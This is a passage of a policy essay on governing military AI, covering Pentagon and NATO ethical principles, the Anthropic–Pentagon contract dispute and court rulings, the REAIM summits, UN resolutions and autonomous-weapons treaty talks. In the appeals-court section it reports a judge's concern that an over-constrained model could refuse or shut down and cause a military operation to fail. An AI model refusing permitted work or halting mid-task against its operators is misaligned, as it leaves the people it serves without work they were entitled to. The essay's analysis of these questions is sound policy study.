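Professional norms look weaker when they consist only of a written code. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave eleven ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading professional body, but these participants' answers did not differ observably from the control group's. A discussion led by one's own commander is a much stronger prompt than a document, which may explain why the two studies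 disagree. Both studies measured what individuals say or do rather than what armies buy.

Reputation gives companies and governments a reason to keep promises that nobody can enforce. A company that breaks one may lose engineers or customers, and an army may lose the trust of its allies. But this only works if outsiders find out about the breach, which is difficult when the work is classified.

### The Pentagon's and NATO's principles

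Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, on the advice of a board of outside experts. NATO's defence ministers agreed on six in October 2021, as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. The two lists overlap almost completely.

| Pentagon, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | What it requires in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | People use judgement and care, and remain answerable for the system |
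| Equitable | Bias mitigation | Developers take deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias, for example in training data |
| Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Developers document data, methods and design so that staff can understand and audit them |
| Reliable | Reliability | Developers define the system's uses and test it within them throughout its life |
| Governable | Governability | Engineers build in ways to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off |
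| (no separate principle) | Lawfulness | Use complies with national and international law, including humanitarian law |

The Pentagon presented its five ethical principles as additions to existing law, so the missing entry matters little. Neither list limits how many weapons a state may have, which is more important for an arms race.

The advisory board's draft was slightly more relevant to preventing an arms race because it mentioned escalation. Its definition of "governable" called for the ability to switch off systems that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". Esper's version mentions only unintended behaviour, which covers escalation without naming it.

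### From "governable" to a test at sea

It is fairly clear how the Pentagon turned the governable principle into practical checks. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, issued guidelines with questions for contractors and programme managers at each stage of a project, including whether they had a process for rolling the system back if something went wrong. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 then made the principles part of the senior review of autonomous weapons.

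A contract for the drone boat described earlier might therefore make an ethical principle testable by requiring the boat to break off an attack within, say, five seconds of a stop order. Testers could give the order during mock attacks and count the failures, and the buyer could withhold payment until the builder fixed them.

However, the Navy wanted that boat for a strait where the enemy jams radio signals, so a jammed boat would never receive the stop order. It would have to detect its own malfunction, which is much harder to build and test. A strict reading of the governable principle might rule out any weapon that nobody can recall, and the Navy would then have to give up the design. Officials can also read the principle more loosely and accept a boat that stops by itself after six hours. The principle doesn't specify which reading is right, and there is no public case of the Pentagon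 choosing the strict one.

### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy for what the administration calls the Department of War. One part is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the strategy instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts the provision gives up any say over which lawful operations its model supports.

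*AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari et al., 2026) describes the Pentagon's approach as "AI-first", with AI supporting decisions from campaign planning to strikes. Hegseth told the department to treat slow adoption as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its developers intend. This reverses the priority of the 2020 programme, which put testing before speed.

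Hegseth does not appear to have formally repealed the five principles, and Directive 3000.09 continued to require them for AI weapons. The strategy mainly changed who can insist on stricter limits than the law does. Requiring only that uses be "lawful" restricts little here, because international humanitarian law does not specifically ban autonomous weapons and the requirement for senior review is only departmental policy. If the Pentagon relaxed that policy, a supplier bound by the new clause would have no contractual grounds to object.

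### Google and OpenAI loosen their limits

Google tried to set its own limits on military AI in 2018, after thousands of employees signed a letter demanding that it stop helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. A few resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and then published AI principles that ruled out weapons and any technology whose main purpose was to injure people. It said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

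The pledge did restrain Google. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But other companies, including the data-analysis firm Palantir, took over its work on Project Maven, which grew from a tool for labelling video into a system that helps officers find and choose targets.

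Google dropped its ban on AI weapons in February 2025. Two of its senior AI executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, justified this by saying that countries were competing for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. A company that reasons this way has accepted the logic of the security dilemma, because it treats its rivals' actions as the reason to abandon its own restraint.

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy explicitly banned "military and warfare" applications. The company then quietly deleted those words, while keeping a ban on using its products to develop weapons or harm people, and said it wanted to permit national security work such as cyber defence. By 2026 all the leading American developers had military customers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses records obtained through a lawsuit to document the military's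 close relationship with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

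The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. In this respect the company was like a state relying on an arms control agreement without inspectors.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft contract language with Under Secretary Emil Michael for three months. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production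 Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The court later observed that the first threat implied that Anthropic endangered national security, while the second implied that the company was essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

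### What each side argued

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes would be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that AI allows monitoring of Americans in ways lawmakers never anticipated, so a promise to stay within the law offered too little protection. It accepted that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

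The Pentagon's strongest argument concerned control during a crisis. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, a delay no commander would want during a missile attack. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the designation, Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

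The underlying democratic argument is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made a practical version of this argument the day after a federal judge ruled for Anthropic in August. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objected to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

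NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the Pentagon also maintained it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the two sides were arguing about who decides how Claude is used, and the limits hardly restricted the Pentagon at the time. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous weapons for offensive use. It also noted that the term has no settled meaning, so the two sides may have had different weapons in mind. A version of Claude that only recommended targets would probably have fallen outside the ban.

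### Two courts reach opposite results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and each went to a different court.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the measures | 8 April: declined to suspend the designation |
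| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The government's only justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, reported that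 the government would probably appeal.

The D.C. Circuit majority considered future versions of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's reply that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The department will need new models, and Anthropic shapes each one through training. Katsas wrote that the question under the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so good intentions were no defence. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that he took seriously the possibility that an over-constrained model could shut down and cause an operation to fail.

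Katsas has a point about updates, since a buyer who wants the latest model has to accept whatever its developer trained into it. Lin answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before approving it. Testing may miss rare behaviours, but that is equally true of models from companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms. The technical risk alone therefore doesn't explain why only Anthropic was excluded.

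Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the 2018 law as aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

As of early December 2026, the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic still stands under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling has set aside the other designation, the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the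 executive in three major cases since 2018.

The outcome will help determine how much money a company can lose by keeping an ethical limit. If the government can respond only by taking its business elsewhere, a company in Anthropic's position loses a contract worth at most $200 million. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. A company willing to give up the contract on principle might not be willing to risk the larger loss.

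### Where the work went

The Pentagon replaced Claude quickly. In early March its chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. On 10 September, about a week after that period ended, Michael told reporters that roughly 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other suppliers. The work on Maven had moved months earlier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports his claim that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Michael was defending his own decision, so his praise for the replacements should be discounted somewhat. The move itself is less doubtful, and nothing public suggests that the armed forces used less AI because of it.

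Anthropic's refusal tested, under favourable conditions, whether suppliers can restrain armies. Michael said the Pentagon had made the mistake of relying solely on Anthropic's model, and Hegseth admired that model. Few suppliers will ever have more bargaining power. The Pentagon responded by making sure that no supplier would have as much again, and in May 2026 it signed contracts with eight AI companies.

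A boycott is much harder to achieve when more companies can do the work. Suppose any one of eight companies could do a job, and each decides independently whether to refuse it. For an even chance that all eight refuse, each must be about 92 per cent likely to do so (0.92⁸ ≈ 0.5). With two companies, 71 per cent would be enough. Companies also watch one another, and refusing is less attractive if a competitor will take the contract anyway. Their position is much like that of the states in the assurance game, where each will hold back only if it trusts the others to do the same.

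Their engineers were more united. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. OpenAI's models still replaced Claude on Maven. In 2018, Google employees had enough influence over their employer to force it out of Maven, but even they could not stop the project.

Refusal by a single supplier may also make weapons less safe. If the companies most worried about reliability turn down work on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon will buy from companies that are less worried or less vocal about it. A cautious supplier that stayed could push for better tests from inside. But a supplier that never refuses has little leverage when it asks for those tests, and Congress and voters learned from Anthropic's public stand about a risk they might otherwise not have heard of.

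The break with Anthropic was incomplete. While the Pentagon was removing Claude, officials were discussing the use of the company's newer model, Mythos, for cyber defence. According to press reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Mythos in the spring.

Foreign governments, including China's, could follow most of this in the newspapers. They could read that the Pentagon had no plans to use Claude in autonomous weapons, but would rather lose a model it admired than commit to that in a contract. The Pentagon may have objected on principle to any supplier's veto, so its refusal doesn't prove that it wanted such weapons. But a signed limit would have been some evidence of restraint, and the Pentagon chose to keep the option open.

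## The Political Declaration and the summits on responsible military AI

While Anthropic was trying to bind a single customer, governments have tried to set standards for one another through two linked efforts that began in 2023 and create no legal duties. The United States led a Political Declaration on how armed forces should develop and use AI. The Netherlands started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), with South Korea as its main partner. Liberal institutionalists would probably begin with efforts like these, because a state risks little by joining and might learn something about the others. But a promise this easy to make may not change what anyone does, and in February 2026 the United States and China both declined to endorse the latest summit's text.

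### Ten measures, most of them already American policy

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023. AGORA's unofficial copy, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), dates the text to 9 November of that year. The declaration covers all military AI, not only weapons, and lists ten measures. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

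| | States should | What the Pentagon already had |
|---|---|---|
| A | Make sure their armed forces adopt and apply these principles | Its own five ethical principles, from 2020 |
| B | Take steps such as legal reviews to keep military AI within international law | Legal reviews of weapons, since 1974 |
| C | Have senior officials oversee "high-consequence" uses, including weapons | Senior approval of some autonomous weapons, since 2012 |
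| D | Take active steps to reduce unintended bias | The "equitable" principle |
| E | Ensure that staff take appropriate care | The "responsible" principle |
| F | Build systems that their own defence staff can understand and audit | The "traceable" principle |
| G | Train users to know a system's limits and not to trust it too readily | Operator training, which the senior review covers |
| H | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | The "reliable" principle |
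| I | Test systems rigorously throughout their lives, and monitor any that keep learning | The "reliable" principle and the tests in Directive 3000.09 |
| J | Be able to detect unintended behaviour and respond, for example by switching a system off | The "governable" principle |

The declaration repeats the Pentagon's ethical principles almost one by one, so the United States could endorse it without changing its policies. The American endorsement is therefore no evidence that the declaration changed anyone's behaviour. Norms often start with one government exporting its own standards, and there is nothing wrong with that. But a country whose army had no testing office and no lawyers who understood software could need years to carry out the same ten measures.

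None of the measures limits how many systems a state builds or how capable they are. A navy could buy a thousand of the drone boats described earlier and still comply, as long as it tested them, trained the operators and had a way to shut them down.

The declaration also offers rivals only limited transparency. Measure F calls for methods and data that are "transparent to and auditable by" a state's own defence personnel, but not foreign governments. The endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying out the measures, but each state decides what is appropriate, without any outside check.

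According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, the process supporting the Political Declaration included a plenary meeting and working groups, but it stopped after the US administration changed in 2025. Horowitz and Kahn write in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the process also included capacity-building, which means helping less experienced armed forces use AI competently.

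By Keohane's reasoning, the meetings were arguably more valuable than the text, but a change of government in just one country was enough to end them.

### Three summits and a shorter list of endorsements

Companies, academics and campaigners attend the REAIM summits alongside governments. Each summit has produced a non-binding text for governments to endorse.

| Summit | Text | Share of delegations that endorsed it | Total endorsements | United States | China |
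|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Most | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Most | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 on the day | 40 by 26 February, 45 by July | No | No |

Most of the totals come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The July figure is the number of countries listed in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

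The Seoul text contained 20 actions but, as Just Security notes, little guidance on how to carry them out. The organisers of the third summit wanted to provide that guidance. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that the summit produced 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and robust testing. The new text also encouraged states to share information about their national oversight, "where consistent with national security".

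Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Delegates also told reporters that tension between the United States and Europe had made countries hesitant to sign anything jointly. RSIS adds that the summit had slipped from 2025 to 2026 and that states had lost momentum in the meantime. Ten more states endorsed the text over the next five months, so some of the shortfall was only delay, but the new total of 45 is still well below Seoul's.

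These explanations are hard to separate because the text became more specific at the same time as American policy changed. Mearsheimer's theory predicts that support will fall as commitments become more demanding. The A Coruña figures fit that prediction, but governments' nervousness about Washington could also explain them.

### Why China and the United States stayed out

The two leading powers, China and the United States, dropped out at different times. In Seoul, China objected mainly to a passage on human involvement in decisions about nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed the full Seoul text, including that passage, but then elected a president with little interest in building international norms. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, the source of the "any lawful use" clause, mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle.

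Li Chijiang, an arms control official at the foreign ministry, led China's delegation to A Coruña. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises the ministry's account of the meeting. Li called on countries to keep weapons under human control and to give up their obsession with absolute military advantage. Li said China would continue to bring AI into its armed forces but would not engage in an AI arms race. The summary gives no official reason for China's refusal to endorse the text.

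Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, suggested several reasons. Jin wrote that principles such as "responsible use" were too vague, that the framework could entrench Western dominance of the technology, and that China was catching up quickly and needed room to develop and deploy its own systems. *Beijing Daily* is the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee, so the government presumably doesn't mind these arguments, but they are not its stated position. The arguments are also in tension, because a text as vague and weak as Jin thought could not have held China back much.

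Jin explained the American refusal differently, as an attempt to protect a technological lead and contain rivals. Jin therefore treated the same decision as self-protection when China made it and as ambition when the United States did. Dean Acheson reasoned similarly about NATO in 1949.

Jin and the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, both described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Brekelmans said that governments want responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do. That fear fits the assurance game at least as well, and in an assurance game better information could ease it.

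In either game, the fear seems out of proportion to the A Coruña text. Testing systems and training operators usually makes an army stronger, and a state could withhold any information it considered sensitive. The minister, Brekelmans, said that the speed of Russia and China made it urgent to develop AI as well as to use it responsibly, and did not treat the principles as a reason to slow down.

### Three recommendations that the summit left out

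The Hague summit had also led to the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an independent body with a two-year mandate from the Dutch government. South Korea launched the commission's report, *Responsible by Design*, at a UN Security Council debate in September 2025.

RSIS compared the report with the A Coruña text and found that states had taken up its general principles but only two of its five core recommendations. They agreed to base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life. They left out the other three:

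- a legally binding agreement that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons
- a permanent forum for dialogue
- a central network of experts to spread knowledge and help countries build up their skills.

RSIS was not surprised. Nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals, and most governments hesitate to pay for another international body. But cost can't be the whole explanation, because a small secretariat costs far less than a fighter aircraft.

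A state can carry out the two remaining recommendations within its own ministry. The three that states dropped would have committed them to one another. A standing forum and a shared pool of experts come close to what liberal institutionalists mean by an institution. States at the summit kept the principles but dropped most of the mechanisms that the theory relies on.

### From the summits to the General Assembly

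After the Seoul summit, the Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the UN General Assembly. Their 2024 resolution, 79/239, asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. According to HCSS, the Hague think tank that published the commission's report, it passed by 159 votes to two, with five abstentions. The United States voted for it.

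Only 31 member states replied. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) compares this with the 73 that had sent views on autonomous weapons a year earlier, which suggests that many governments had not yet worked out a position on the wider subject. The secretary-general's report of June 2025 recommended a dedicated process open to all states. It also recorded a worry that initiatives outside the UN, however useful, could fragment the effort. RSIS thinks the UN and summit tracks complement each other, since the same two countries sponsored the resolutions and co-chaired the summits.

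The next resolution, 80/58, did little more than arrange three days of informal talks, yet the United States voted against it. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports a vote of 166 to 5 in the Assembly's disarmament committee on 6 November 2025. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 167 to 5. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the five votes against as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, which fits its stated preference for working through the UN.

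American diplomats said that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology and over American forces. They also argued that settling the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

The Americans were right about where the sponsors hoped to go, though their response sounds excessive for a three-day meeting. Just Security suggested that the meeting might lead to a formal UN working group, and the Carnegie Endowment's plan for a "regime complex" openly treats non-binding norms as a possible first step towards law. Supporters and opponents seem to agree on the likely direction but disagree about whether it is a good one. Non-binding measures that are meant to look harmless may therefore put off the governments that expect them to lead to law.

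Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, co-sponsored the 2025 resolution but were not on Spain's list of countries that endorsed the A Coruña text. They may have been willing to discuss limits on military AI but reluctant to commit to anything while a hostile neighbour made no commitments. But Finland, Norway and Ukraine also border Russia and endorsed the text, so geography explains at best part of the pattern.

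The UN talks on military AI took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls them the first such gathering under UN auspices. Speakers discussed systems already in use, including Maven, which had helped US forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia rejected any binding measure. Participants reached no consensus on what to do, but largely agreed that more talks would be useful.

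*AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the UN discussions as a new forum for international norms, but it is uncertain whether the forum will last. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked governments to consider next steps for the Assembly's autumn session. As of early December, it is unclear whether the Assembly has adopted another resolution on military AI in general. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* covers a separate resolution on autonomous weapons.

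### How norms are supposed to spread

Supporters of voluntary declarations can argue that not every great power needs to sign at the start. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argued in 1998 that international norms spread in stages. A few committed governments and campaigners persuade others until the norm reaches a tipping point. After that, states adopt it in a "cascade", largely because they want to look respectable, and eventually they follow it out of habit.

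Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it. A third of the UN's 193 members is 64 or 65, so the Seoul text may have come close. The A Coruña text had 45 endorsements, or 23 per cent of members. The theory also requires the adopters to include the states without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose, which is harder to meet. For a norm about military AI, those states very likely include the United States and China.

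A simple example shows how one departure can stop a cascade. There are ten states, one of them a great power whose signature counts as three. Each of the other nine signs once the running total reaches its threshold, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The great power signs first, bringing the total to 3, and the two most willing states raise it to 5. That is enough for the state with a threshold of 4, and the rest follow in turn until all ten have signed.

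If the great power stays out, the two most willing states still sign, but no others do. Seven states that would otherwise have signed now decline, although their views on AI are unchanged.

This is roughly what delegates described in A Coruña, where uncertainty about the United States made other governments hesitate. Their hesitation also weakens the evidence from the earlier summits. If some governments held back in 2026 because of the United States, some may have signed in 2023 and 2024 for the same reason, and their signatures would then be better evidence of their alliances than of their military practice. Just Security concludes that a global cascade has become harder to achieve, particularly since so much of the world's AI comes from the United States.

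Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to continue regardless. The Netherlands, South Korea, Singapore and Spain have hosted or co-hosted the summits, and they could offer training and practical advice to countries that need it. In the example, this help would lower the thresholds of the remaining states. The approach could work, but probably slowly. Nobody had announced a fourth summit when the third one ended.

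### Looking for a state that changed course

Signatures affect an arms race only if they change laws, policies or purchases. A sensible policy in an endorsing state doesn't prove that signing changed anything, because the states most willing to endorse principles are often those that already follow them.

NATO's members are the clearest case, because they agreed on six very similar principles in October 2021, more than a year before the first summit. Twenty-two of the 45 countries on Spain's list already belonged to the alliance at that time. If the Dutch or Italian armed forces now keep better records of how they train their software, NATO's strategy is at least as likely a cause as the A Coruña summit.

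Comparing endorsing states with others would help in estimating the declarations' effect. In an invented example, the share of endorsing states with a written policy on military AI rises from 40 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2026, while the share among other states rises from 10 to 20 per cent. The general trend might account for ten of the endorsers' twenty percentage points, which would leave ten for the declarations. Even ten would overstate their effect if the endorsers had been drafting their policies before they signed.

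The most promising places to look for an effect are countries outside NATO that had no such principles before 2023. Kenya hosted the summits' regional consultations for Africa in 2024 and 2025, and its defence minister met the director of UNIDIR in A Coruña to discuss further cooperation. UNIDIR (2026) claims that the consultations translated an international debate into "regional and national relevance". UNIDIR isn't a neutral judge, since it has advised the summits' hosts and helped run the consultations, but the claim is plausible because an official who has never had to write a testing policy may well borrow one from a summit document.

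UNIDIR also published a report on the consultations, which includes national policies and figures on the assurances states want when they buy different kinds of military AI. The figures show which assurances officials consider important, but not that a ministry turned down a supplier for failing to provide them. Better evidence would be a contract that a ministry rewrote after endorsing one of the texts, and records showing that it had intended to buy the system without the new conditions.

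Even that would usually be evidence of risk reduction, not restraint, since a ministry that demands better documentation before buying 200 drones still buys them all. The summits' supporters are not necessarily aiming for restraint. Horowitz and Kahn hope to reduce the risks "without constraining states from using this important technology".

The Pentagon is under orders to rewrite Directive 3000.09, which may soon test the declaration in another way. If the new version drops the senior reviews of autonomous weapons without replacing them, it will be hard to reconcile with measure C of the declaration, which the United States itself promoted. The other endorsing states could object, but the plenary meetings where they might have done so have stopped.

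## Negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty

Unlike a declaration or a summit text, a treaty would legally require its parties to give up some weapons and accept limits on others. Since 2013, governments have discussed such a treaty for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that now has 128 parties. In November 2026, they met to decide whether to start negotiating one. After arguing through the last night, they agreed to keep drafting a text but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

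### Thirteen years of talks by consensus

The Convention's rules are in protocols on particular kinds of weapon, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a decision. The consensus rule keeps the big military powers in the talks, since the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the Convention and know that other states can't outvote them. It also limits any agreed text to what the most reluctant government will accept.

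| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The parties agree to hold informal expert meetings, which begin the next year |
| 2016 | A review conference sets up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party |
| 2019 | The group agrees on 11 guiding principles, including human responsibility for decisions to use weapons |
| 2021 | The next review conference ends without an agreement to negotiate |
| 2023 | The parties ask the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" |
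| September 2026 | The group adopts the elements |
| November 2026 | A third review conference asks the group to turn the elements into an instrument by 2028 |

The 2023 mandate, reprinted in United Nations (2025), let diplomats draft rules before deciding whether the rules would be binding. This made drafting easier, but it also makes their agreement weak evidence of support for a treaty, since a government will accept stricter wording if it expects to remain free to ignore it.

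The talks soon fell short of their sponsors' hopes. UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* reported that in October 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross urged leaders to conclude a treaty by 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, told ThePrint that the talks would realistically miss that deadline. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

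Support for negotiating grew, however. In 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the number at more than 70 by August 2026.

### A ban on some weapons and limits on the rest

Most supporters of a treaty favour a "two-tier" approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The best-known proposal comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, which set out its position in May 2021. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) restated that position for diplomats preparing for the November conference.

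One ban would cover unpredictable weapons, whose effects their users cannot adequately understand and predict. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that a weapon could be unpredictable by design or become so during use. A drone that keeps learning after launch might fall under this ban because its software would have changed since engineers tested it.

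The other ban would cover weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to outlaw autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The phrase closely follows the 1997 mine ban treaty's definition of an antipersonnel mine. The proposal also covers any weapon whose target profile, the pattern of sensor data it looks for before it fires, represents a person.

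The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using an autonomous weapon that targets people would not risk breaking the law. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, but a sensor that recognises a human shape may not recognise that the person is surrendering. The ICRC also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of these weapons. The proposed ban on them would not protect tank crews, since an anti-tank weapon targets the vehicle.

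All other autonomous weapons would remain legal, within limits on their targets and on the area, duration and scale of their use. The ICRC would allow them to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as warships, tanks and radars. This would exclude objects that are only temporarily lawful targets, such as a bus carrying troops, because the bus may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

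The limits on duration and scale matter because the risk of a mistaken attack grows with the number of vessels encountered. Suppose the drone boat described earlier wrongly attacks one in every 1,000 civilian vessels it meets, and that it meets five an hour. In six hours it meets 30, and the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 1 − 0.999^30, or about 3 per cent. With the same software, the chance rises to 57 per cent if the boat stays out for a week, or to 45 per cent if the navy sends out 20 such boats for six hours.

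| Weapon | Under the Red Cross proposal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone boat that hunts missile boats for six hours | Legal, within limits | Missile boats are military by nature |
| The same boat, hunting ferries that carry troops | Illegal | A ferry is military only while the enemy uses it |
| Sentry gun that fires at anyone who crosses a line | Illegal | It targets people |
| Drone that rewrites its own targeting rules in flight | Illegal if users cannot predict the result | Its effects are unpredictable |
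| Homing missile fired at a ship an officer has picked | Not covered | A person chose the target |

The expert group's text is weaker. Its December 2025 draft would have limited autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature, but that limit was gone by the following July. The draft never included a ban on targeting people. It did prohibit the use of weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as existing law requires, and in August the ICRC urged governments to keep that sentence. By November the ICRC was complaining that the final version left out a ban on unpredictable weapons, despite wide support for one.

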